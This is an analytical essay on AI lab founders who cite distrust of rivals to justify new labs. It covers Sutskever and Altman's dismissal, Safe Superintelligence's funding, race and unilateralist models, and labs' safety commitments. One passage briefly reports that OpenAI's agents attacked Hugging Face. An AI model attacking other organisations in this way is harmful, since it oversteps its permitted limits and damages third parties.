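Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly either way about losing Altman, but nearly all of them threatened to resign. Brockman quit. Murati became interim chief executive and then moved to rehire Altman, whose conduct she had helped Sutskever document, as Fortune (2023) reported.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. According to Fortune (2026), he signed the letter calling for Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His reversal is therefore weak evidence that he trusted Altman again. He said publicly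 that he regretted his part in the dismissal, and he lost his board seat when Altman came back.

During that weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic proposed to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and were excited about the idea, but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks lasted "extremely briefly" and ended because of those obstacles, but he didn't know what they were.

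Sutskever was recalling, two years later, a plan he had disliked. He gave this account in response to OpenAI's lawyer, who had first asked a series of questions about Toner's connections to the Amodei family. OpenAI had an interest in making Altman's dismissal look like an opportunity for a rival. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. If he remembered correctly, the directors who had just dismissed Altman for lack of candor were willing to consider giving OpenAI to people who had left it three years earlier over the same complaint.

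### What the law firm found

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including Sutskever, and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released only a summary when the review ended in March 2024 (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

According to the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that:

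- a breakdown in trust between the earlier board and Altman had led to the dismissal;
- the board's public statement of November 17 accurately described its decision and its reasons;
- the board had not acted out of concern about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing AI, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners;
- the board had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond;
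- the board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The summary contains no finding on whether Altman lied. The second point means that lack of candor was the board's actual reason, not that the accusation was true. The last point doesn't clear him either, because a board can have good grounds to dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct doesn't require it. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Sutskever said he had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

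Many accounts present the crisis as a clash between caution and commerce. *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, in the Israeli business daily Globes, says that Sutskever wanted to restrict the models for safety and that Altman wanted a company driven by profit. The review and the public parts of the deposition fit a dispute over honesty and management better. But Sutskever did connect that dispute to safety. At the trial he said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. A director can think that no current product is dangerous and still doubt that a company will handle a more powerful system well if its executives can't rely on what its leader tells them.

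### A lab with one product

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. In June he announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Fortune, 2024). They used "superintelligence" to mean AI more capable than people, and they proposed to build a safe version without selling anything before it was finished. Safe Superintelligence described itself as the first "straight-shot" lab, "with one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

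The founders wanted to work on safety and capabilities together, advancing capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". They said that having a single aim would spare them "management overhead or product cycles", and that their business model would keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They said this approach would let them "scale in peace".

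The founders complain about incentives but name no company that suffers from them. OODA Loop took the passage to be about the pressure on AI teams at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, a natural inference since Sutskever and Levy had just come from OpenAI. Asked under oath why he left, Sutskever said he had "a big new vision" that seemed to him better suited to a new company. He said the company's purpose was "to do a new and different kind of research".

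His OpenAI shares and lawyers may have made him discreet, but his later statements about research support the answer he gave. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said AI was now returning to research. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, reports his view that more data and computing would still bring progress but probably not another fundamental leap, because today's models generalize far worse than people do. Someone who believes this has a reason to leave a lab focused on scaling, whether or not its chief executive is honest.

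Sutskever's distrust of Altman in 2023 is about as well established as anything in these disputes, because he wrote it down at the time and later confirmed it under oath. The claim that he founded Safe Superintelligence because of this distrust is an inference. He stayed at OpenAI for six months after the crisis, and he opposed handing the company to Anthropic, whose founders shared his low opinion of Altman.

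Sutskever also doesn't seem to think that putting better people in charge would solve the problem. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at gaining and using power, and that choosing among such people will be like choosing between politicians. He said it would be very hard, though not impossible, for someone people would call a saint to end up in that position. By that reasoning, nobody should rely on Sutskever's character either, and his lab's claim to be safer depends on whether its design works.

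### Whether the design removes the pressure

A lab with no customers has no release schedule to meet and no subscribers to lose to a competitor. This removes one source of haste, the one the founders named. But the lab still has to buy computing power and pay researchers. Without revenue, it can do so only with investors' money, so it depends on investors more than a lab with sales does.

Safe Superintelligence has had no trouble finding investors. It raised $1 billion within four months of its launch and another $2 billion in 2025, when it reached a valuation of $32 billion. CTech lists Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital among its backers. Nvidia and Google's owner, Alphabet, which builds competing models, also invested in 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

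Nvidia invested again in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026. Neither company disclosed the amount, but a person briefed on the deal told Seetharaman of Reuters that it was $5 billion. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites *The Economist* as saying the company has raised $8 billion in total since it was founded, while Globes puts the total at $7 billion.

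These investors have been patient by ordinary standards, putting billions of dollars over two years into a company with nothing to sell. Investors in other labs have been patient too. Singh reports that 29 new research labs founded over two years had raised $23 billion between them, and that fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. Even so, Globes reported in August 2026, without naming a source, that some of Safe Superintelligence's investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. One investor, Gavin Baker of Atreides Management, had already said on a podcast that the lab planned to release its first model that month, before the lab itself had announced a date.

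Safe Superintelligence's founders wrote that their "team, investors, and business model are all aligned", but didn't say in their launch text what the investors had agreed to. OpenAI at least published limits on its investors in 2019, though these didn't resolve the conflict between profit and its mission. Safe Superintelligence announced no cap on returns and no outside body with power over its managers. The only publicly known protection against impatient investors is Sutskever's willingness to refuse them.

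Computing costs make that promise harder to keep. Sutskever guessed in 2017 that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware, and his new lab has already raised close to that sum. But the money would cover only about six months of a single Anthropic computing contract, at the monthly price agreed with SpaceX in May 2026. Anthropic uses much of its capacity to serve customers, and Safe Superintelligence doesn't have to do that. Sutskever's emphasis on new ideas is also partly a bet that a lab can get further with less computing power.

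Sutskever still needs a large computer to test the ideas that work. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that when news of the Nvidia deal came out, the lab posted that its research had become "worth scaling" and that it would have ten times as much computing power within a year. Nvidia (2026) said it had invested after getting "rare access" to the lab's closely guarded research. The two companies will also work together on Nvidia's computing platforms.

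Nvidia may push less for a product than a venture fund would, because it earns money when the lab buys processors, whether or not the lab sells anything. Globes expects much of the $5 billion to return to Nvidia that way. But a lab that increases its computing tenfold will probably need a larger funding round next time, and new investors will want a reason to pay more.

The lab also has to compete for staff. It has kept its team small, at a little over 50 people in California and Tel Aviv, which holds down the payroll and leaves fewer people for rivals to recruit. Levy wrote after the Nvidia deal that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer". But one of the three founders, Gross, has already left for Meta, a far larger company that sells products and advertising, and Sutskever and Levy now run the lab. Founders leave for many reasons, and his departure doesn't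 prove that money mattered more to him than the mission, but it does show that protection from product cycles wasn't enough to keep everyone who had signed the founding statement.

### The straight shot reconsidered

By November 2025 Sutskever was less committed to releasing nothing before superintelligence. According to *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an online summary of his interview with Patel, he told Patel that the straight-shot plan still stood but might change, either because superintelligence could take a long time to build or because having powerful AI out in the world was valuable.

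Either reason could have persuaded him without pressure from investors. If people learn about AI's dangers by using it, a lab that reveals nothing until it has built superintelligence deprives them of the chance to prepare. He also discussed how the lab's model would learn from its work in the world after release, which it can't do in a closed laboratory. But a lab that waits for superintelligence may also wait a long time for revenue, and if it ran short of money, it could give the same reasons for selling something early. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether those reasons or the need for money had changed his mind.

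In late August 2026, Safe Superintelligence seemed close to releasing a model. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just received access to what would be the most important new model of the year. He didn't name it, but the press connected it with Safe Superintelligence. According to rumors, the model could keep learning after training by updating its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, as it read. Today's models mostly hold new information only for the length of a conversation.

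Globes' experts thought the lab might have solved this problem, but they were not at all sure that it had built a safer model. Continual learning would complicate the lab's safety promise because developers usually test a model before they release it. If its weights keep changing afterwards, the model in use is no longer the version they tested.

The release Baker had predicted had not happened by the end of August. In October, Singh described the lab only by its goal and its funding, and there still appears to have been no release by early December 2026.

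机器之心 found in August that Safe Superintelligence had made no research results public in two years, and that for most of that time its website held only a short mission statement and a link for job applicants. Sutskever had argued as early as 2016 that a careful lab should share less as AI came closer, so the secrecy is consistent with his views. But he asks people to believe that safety will "always" stay ahead of capabilities, and he has not said how the lab measures either one or who would stop the work if safety fell behind. Nvidia has seen some of the research, but its stake in the lab gives it a reason to praise what it saw.

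## Whether distrust of a rival justifies founding another lab

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence had different complaints about the developers they distrusted, but they shared an argument for starting another lab:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not we do.
2. We cannot trust the developer now in the lead.
3. We are more trustworthy.
4. Adding our lab to the field will make a good outcome more likely.
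5. Therefore we should build AGI ourselves.

None of the founders wrote the argument out in this form. Nielsen's *How AI Labs Proliferate* reduces it to a joke in which people look at 14 competing labs, agree that none can be trusted with superintelligence, and decide to build it themselves, so there are soon 15 labs. The joke works because people can reuse the argument indefinitely, and anyone who distrusts the fifteenth lab can found a sixteenth. The argument could still be right every time if each new lab were safer than the ones before it and did little to speed up the others.

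### Where the founders differ

Altman and Musk each started a lab assuming that nobody was likely to stop AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build AI first and because he thinks careful developers can make it safe. Safe Superintelligence's founders relied least on the argument that AI is inevitable, and wrote about superintelligence mainly as their own goal.

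Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He says a new technology develops in whatever direction is profitable, and that regulation can change which directions are profitable. Amodei partly agrees, since he believes the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. Even if someone is bound to build AGI eventually, a founder can affect when it arrives and how many companies are racing at the time, so its inevitability wouldn't show that another lab is harmless.

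The founders also disagree about whom to distrust. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in 2017 that they were worried Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an AGI dictatorship. In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Amodei cited Hassabis as an example of trust between competitors. According to Mint, Amodei said he had known Hassabis for 15 years and that their companies "swap safety ideas all the time". Both judgments could be correct if Hassabis is honest but holds too much power. Still, well-informed insiders have reached nearly opposite conclusions about him, so a founder's distrust of a rival is weak evidence until the founder gives specific reasons.

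Distrust of a rival also does not show that the new founders are more trustworthy. A researcher who catches a chief executive lying learns very little about how the researcher would behave in that job, with the same investors and competitors. OpenAI's founders seem to have believed in 2015 that they would be the responsible ones, but founders of later labs left or opposed OpenAI.

The founders differ most over how another lab would help. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google that only had to be strong enough to prevent a monopoly, although Altman also planned to build the first general AI. Amodei wanted Anthropic to change how its competitors behave, which it could do without beating them. Musk wanted xAI to give its AI the right values, which matter only if that AI becomes powerful. Safe Superintelligence depends even more on finishing first, or close to it, because it has published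 no research that a competitor could copy.

### A simple model of entry

A little arithmetic shows how much the argument requires. The numbers here are invented for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose one lab leads the field and will build AGI if nobody else enters. Its chance of causing a catastrophe is *r*. A new lab has a lower chance, *e*, of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and it wins with probability *w*. But its arrival makes everyone hurry, which adds *d* to the risk whoever wins. The total risk after entry is

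*we* + (1 − *w*)*r* + *d*

and it is lower than *r* only if *w*(*r* − *e*) is greater than *d*. In words, the new lab's safety advantage, multiplied by its chance of winning, has to exceed the harm from added haste.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent if the leader wins and 10 percent if the new lab wins, and the new lab has a 25 percent chance of winning. Founding the new lab then lowers the expected risk by a quarter of 10 points, or 2.5 points. But if the added competition makes labs rush and adds 3 points of risk, founding the lab raises the overall risk by half a point, even though the new lab is half as risky as the leader.

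| Case | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 20% |
| The new lab enters and causes no haste | 17.5% |
| It enters and adds 3 points through haste | 20.5% |
| As above, but its own risk is 5% | 19.25% |
| As above with its own risk at 10%, but its example cuts the leader's risk to 19% | 19.75% |

Founders can easily overlook the risk that haste adds because they tend to compare themselves with the leader. The new lab's safety advantage matters only if it wins, but haste adds risk whichever lab wins. A lab usually improves its chance of winning by raising more money and training larger models sooner, and its competitors will respond. If it is cautious instead, it keeps its own risk down but may lose the race. Founders may also overrate how safe their lab is. If its real risk is 18 percent rather than 10, the benefit falls to half a percentage point.

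The benefit also shrinks as more careful labs enter the field. Suppose two labs are equally likely to win, one with a 20 percent risk and the other with a 10 percent risk. A third lab, also with a 10 percent risk, then takes a quarter of the total chance of winning, half from each. It is safer than only one of the labs it displaces, so it lowers the overall risk by 1.25 percentage points, instead of the 2.5 it would if the whole quarter came from the riskier lab. Anyone who founds a lab today out of distrust of OpenAI also takes some of Anthropic's chance of winning, and possibly some of Google DeepMind's.

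The last row of the table adds good influence. If the new lab's example lowers the leader's risk by *i*, entry is worthwhile when *w*(*r* − *e*) + (1 − *w*)*i* is greater than *d*. With the figures above, lowering the leader's risk by less than one point is enough to outweigh the haste. A lab with no chance of winning, or one no safer than the leader, could therefore still do good if its influence outweighed the haste it caused. The influence can also be negative, if the leader drops precautions to keep up.

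OpenAI's founders feared both a dictatorship and an accident. A second lab might make a dictatorship less likely but an accident more likely, so a founder who worries mainly about concentrated power will see more value in starting one than a founder who worries mainly about losing control of the technology.

### Evidence that rivalry sped up AI

The best evidence of haste is the release of ChatGPT. Four anonymous sources told Reuters, for The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, that when OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman immediately ordered staff to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

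If the story is right, news of Anthropic's work was enough to speed up OpenAI, even though Anthropic hadn't released anything. No promise by Anthropic to be careful with its own chatbot could have prevented this, since OpenAI was reacting to the existence of a serious competitor.

It's harder to say how much difference this made. Training a frontier language model takes longer than two weeks, so Altman could have hurried only the product, not the underlying model. OpenAI might otherwise have released a similar chatbot some months later. But ChatGPT's success drew far more money and effort into language models across the industry, so releasing it even slightly earlier may have made that boom start sooner.

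Whether a few months matter depends on when they are lost. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that another year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. He also thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behavior from models that weak. On his view, the haste of 2022 did harm only if it brought the dangerous stage closer. It probably did to some extent, since the money that came in after ChatGPT's release paid for the computers and staff used to build later models.

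Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, told Reuters that each new release from OpenAI or Anthropic leads people to expect one from the other. Their plans to sell shares have followed the same pattern. Many advisers had expected OpenAI to move first, but Anthropic announced a confidential filing on June 1, 2026, and OpenAI followed a week later. A quick share sale brings both companies closer to investors who will judge them against each other every quarter, though it doesn't by itself make a model more dangerous.

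### What the race model predicts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written two years before OpenAI opened, mathematically models a race to build the first powerful AI in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum called µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

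When µ is high, teams differ greatly in ability and gain little by cutting corners. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing to a competitor that succeeds safely. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where the team thinks a competitor's success would be as bad as a disaster. A team can have high enmity without personally disliking its competitor. Musk came close to the top of the scale in 2016 when he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad, and any founder who says that a rival can't be trusted with AGI gives a reason for high enmity.

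In the simplest version, no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, so each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A small cut in a team's safety level raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. The team's gain from winning is its safety level multiplied by its enmity. But if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, so the expected loss is the size of the cut divided by *n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the expected gain equals the expected loss, at a safety level of µ/(*n* × enmity). The chance of disaster is 1 minus that level, or zero if µ is at least as large as *n* × enmity.

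With µ set at 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |

A bitter split can raise both the number of teams and the enmity between them. If two teams with an enmity of 0.5 became three teams with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 67 percent. These figures follow from very simple assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show why a schism could be worse than the arrival of a friendly competitor.

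The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent when each team knows its own capability, and it stays at 67 percent when each also knows the other's. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. They think dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams forgot each other's capabilities. A breakaway lab divides a team, but its members still know a good deal about the lab they left. Amodei, for example, had run OpenAI's research before he left to compete with it.

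More teams can lower the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability. The weak teams then take the risks, and a larger field makes it less likely that one of them will win. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five. For this to apply to AI labs, skill would have to matter much more than haste, and labs would have to know little about each other. Labs don't fit the second condition well, because they publish test scores, hire each other's staff and release products that anyone can try.

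The founders could fairly object that the race model leaves out the main point of their argument. Its teams all have the same goals and respond to pressure in the same way, so none is more trustworthy than another, and no team can teach another to be safer. The model is therefore best read as an estimate of the haste in the entry model. It doesn't show whether a particular new lab would be better than the one it opposes.

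### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning founders may start too many labs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want to serve the common good and can each take some drastic step alone. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the step would do good. If it would do harm, most may see this and hold back, but it will still happen if one person is optimistic enough to act. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that one of them will be that optimistic.

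If *N* people decide independently whether to take a harmful step, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose that founding another lab would do harm, and that ten groups able to found one each have a 20 percent chance of misjudging it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 89 percent. On average, two would. In many of the paper's examples, the damage is done once one person acts, but each additional AI lab can add to the haste.

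The physicist Joseph Rotblat is one of the paper's historical cases, and his reasoning was close to that of the AI founders. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He first resolved to tell no one, but when war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He then confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. But his case shows that fear of a rival can persuade a conscientious person to start what he had wanted to prevent, and that he may learn only afterwards how far behind the rival was.

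They assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it, which every founder of a breakaway lab would dispute. Anthropic's founders thought the world needed their lab in particular, not just another lab. The formula can be adapted so that each group judges whether its own entry would do good, but then the errors would probably be biased toward entering, since people tend to overrate their own honesty.

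The 89 percent figure also depends on the groups judging independently, but AI founders have worked together, read the same books and in some cases shared a house. If either all ten groups made the same mistake or none did, the chance of a wrongful entry would fall to 20 percent, but a mistake would lead all ten to enter. AI labs' judgments are somewhere between fully independent and identical.

A careful founder could correct for the curse by judging his plan's value on the assumption that he is the most optimistic of everyone who could have tried it, much as a sensible bidder at an auction assumes that the highest bid is probably too high. In one worked example in the paper, a person acting alone needs only an estimated value above zero, but each person should require 0.54 before acting if there are two of them, and 1 if there are four. The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So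 Cursed* similarly argues that agents who reason properly about their situation can avoid most of the curse. This defends founders who reason that way, but nothing in the published emails from 2015 shows Altman or Musk asking why other people who could have started such a lab had not done so.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to the group, for example through a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could settle its safety together, and the halt lasted until their conference at Asilomar the following February. A vote among people who run AI labs would be biased toward building the technology, because most people who judged it too dangerous never acquired the means to build it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this difficulty in general terms and consider a wider vote among everyone affected.

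*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, objects that the historical record favors acting alone. The original paper concedes that mavericks and dissidents brought about much of what people now regard as progress, but replies that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that a bias toward it did some good. Silicon Valley in the 2020s isn't hostile to people who start companies, and investors put billions into AI labs without products, so the historical defense of lone action is weak there.

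### Whether a careful lab improves its rivals

Amodei's main defense of Anthropic is what he calls a "race to the top". He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff, customers and good press to push other companies to adopt them. It doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He claims that this strategy could make the total risk from AI lower than if Anthropic didn't exist, and that the company's record supports it. In terms of the entry model, he is claiming that Anthropic's good influence on other companies outweighs the haste it adds.

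Amodei describes one way it works. He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and when they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. "Almost without fail," he writes, once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is believable, because labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei names neither a practice nor a company in this passage, and he is reporting a success of his own strategy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suggests that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other labs a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

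A clearer case came in September 2026. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Almost at once, Altman publicly called this a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic may not deserve all the credit, because OpenAI had its own reasons to accept outside scrutiny. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and Altman said that his company had been discussing the pace of development intensively for weeks. The pledge also had to be carried out. By November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but he did not say the same of OpenAI. Musk also endorsed the call to slow down. He added that companies could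 withhold new capabilities from the public, but that research itself was unlikely to slow.

Safety frameworks are an older example. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, OpenAI and xAI published similar frameworks. This order of events fits a race to the top, but governments and outside researchers were also asking for such documents. Mowshowitz's low opinion of xAI's framework suggests that labs in such a race can copy the form of a practice without much of its content.

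Amodei admits "a real tension" in his strategy, because a lab has more influence on its rivals when it leads them, but "being ahead also accelerates the field." He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a lab that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz bases his main objection on these two admissions, arguing that Anthropic induces other labs to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and that it could have had some of the good influence from second place. He also considers the standards at Anthropic's "top" badly inadequate, in which case rivals who matched them would still be unsafe.

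It is therefore important to know how much a lab loses by staying slightly behind, but nobody has measured this. OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out in response to a younger and much smaller company, so a lab can make its rivals rush even when it isn't ahead. Anthropic's good influence also began before it pulled ahead, if Amodei is right that its reputation helped it recruit from the start.

### Forcing standards on the rest

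In June 2026, Amodei called for trustworthy companies to press their standards on the rest. He said that some people don't do the right thing on their own, but that "there's not much they can do" once a majority of the industry does it. Unlike the race to the top, this approach doesn't require a rival to be sincere or even to want good recruits. Because it needs a majority, it also gives distrustful founders a reason to start a lab instead of only criticizing one.

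Even if most AI developers adopted safety standards, their good behavior wouldn't protect anyone if one developer ignored the standards and built a much more powerful system first. Passengers could avoid an airline that refused a safety rule, but customers can't as easily punish an AI company for a dangerous experiment in its own data center. The majority would need a way to stop the holdout, which in practice probably means the law. Amodei seems to accept this, since his November essay proposes legislation covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and the overall pace of development.

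Competition law may also hinder safety cooperation between labs. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that the law is meant to stop rival companies from jointly restricting what they sell, and that labs might break it by agreeing to delay a model or by sharing sensitive information. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter them. He wants Congress or the regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation are legal. Amodei, too, wrote in September that some forms of coordination would need government support.

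Karpf doubts that the companies should have this role at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, while telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. He questions whether an industry should be allowed to police itself and says people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Brockman and Sutskever objected to Musk's plan to control OpenAI on similar grounds, and their objection would also apply to an industry majority led by Amodei, however honest he is.

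### Research, policy and the alternatives to a new lab

Founders also say that they need to build powerful models to study them. Amodei now says that current models offer almost endless insight into how AI goes wrong, and he compares using 2023's models to work on such problems to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, safety researchers today need access to the best systems. But Anthropic was already building large models in 2021, when they were even weaker than in 2023, so his comparison weakens the argument that it needed to enter the field that early to study dangerous behavior. He could answer that a lab takes years to build and that Anthropic wouldn't have today's models to study if it had waited.

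People can also get access to a lab's models without owning a lab. Amodei's embedded evaluators would see models and training methods from inside, and their employer wouldn't have to compete. Felstead lists other steps existing labs could take together, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents to one another, pooling computers for safety work, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a pilot exercise in 2025. But such arrangements depend on labs being willing to let others in, and in 2020 Amodei had no reason to expect OpenAI to let a departed critic inspect its work.

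Running a lab also gives its founders a say in policy debates. Governments listen to people who build the systems, partly because those people know things that outsiders can't. Amodei has used this position to argue for regulation, and says he has been accused of hype and of trying to capture the regulators as a result. The accusation of capture is hard to rebut because the rules he proposes would also bind Anthropic's competitors. A university scientist has less to gain from such rules, but also less access to the governments that would make them.

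The founders argue that they should build AGI themselves because they can't trust the leader, but they don't compare these alternatives. Amodei did consider one, moving to DeepMind. That would have brought his group's caution to an existing lab without creating another competitor. But he would have had much less influence over how the lab was run, and his group, having just lost a struggle for control at OpenAI, might reasonably have expected to lose another at Google.

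### Labs founded without a claim to be more trustworthy

Researchers leave AI labs to start new ones for many reasons, and most of the new labs, such as Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab, don't seem to need a moral accusation against a rival to justify their founding. The money invested in the new research labs Singh counted suggests a simpler explanation for much of the growth. Investors will pay well-known researchers to pursue their own ideas, and researchers like to choose what they work on and own part of the result.

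The founders of the four labs started out of distrust had motives of this kind too, most clearly Sutskever, who wanted to pursue a new research vision. Some of the four might have been founded anyway. Nielsen's joke is therefore a better account of how founders justify new labs than of why there are so many.

The value of founding another lab depends partly on how many already exist. When OpenAI opened in 2015, its founders saw only one serious competitor, so a second well-funded lab could greatly increase the pressure on everyone to move quickly. A lab founded in 2026 joins a field that is already racing and probably speeds it up less. But it also has a smaller chance of winning and less influence over the leaders, so the case for founding it isn't necessarily any better.

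A founder who makes no accusation may also do less damage to relations between labs. Some staff who left OpenAI for Thinking Machines were able to go back, while Amodei and Altman have spent years questioning each other's conduct. In the race model, a third team that joins two others at an enmity of 0.5 raises the chance of disaster to 33 percent, half the chance if all three regarded a competitor's success as a catastrophe. Distrust may be justified, and a founder who has seen real dishonesty shouldn't hide it to avoid conflict. But distrust gives every lab, including the founder's own, a stronger reason to win at the expense of safety.

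## How the labs' conduct compares with their claims

The founders' argument depends on their own lab behaving better than the one they distrusted. OpenAI has existed for eleven years and Anthropic for nearly six, so outsiders can compare what each promised with what it did. There is less evidence about xAI, and almost none about Safe Superintelligence, which has released nothing.

### Promises that became expensive

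OpenAI's founders promised a nonprofit without financial obligations. OpenAI partly abandoned that promise in 2019, when it created a for-profit arm and capped its investors' returns. In 2025 it removed the cap and turned this arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. It had also planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors.

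OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had expected, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. It also argues that the nonprofit can do more good now because it owns a large stake in a very valuable company. Musk and other critics answer that OpenAI collected money and goodwill as a charity and then gave much of the benefit to shareholders. Their case is helped by OpenAI's decision to remove the cap on investors' returns, because its leaders expected AGI to bring in the enormous profits that the cap would have sent to the nonprofit.

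Anthropic made its best-known promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the newsletter Memorandum, it pledged not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures beforehand. On February 24, 2026, it replaced this pledge with a policy of pausing only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. It also turned some of its safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and promised to publish safety goals and grade itself on them.

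Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an online essay, explains the new policy's reasoning that a lab that pauses alone leaves the lead to the developers with the weakest protections. *the trust*, an anonymous essay, lists other reasons Anthropic gave: a "zone of ambiguity" was muddling its public case for safety, a political climate hostile to regulation made the pledge an easy target, and the strictest requirements needed coordination across the industry.

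Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that Anthropic replaced the one provision that could have prevented a release with one that only documents it. The essay notes that investors valued the company at about $4 billion when it made the pledge. GovAI, a research center on AI policy, was more sympathetic. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it agreed that a lab can't solve this problem alone, found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and thought an honest limit was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But GovAI warned about the effect on other companies, many of which had modeled their policies on Anthropic's.

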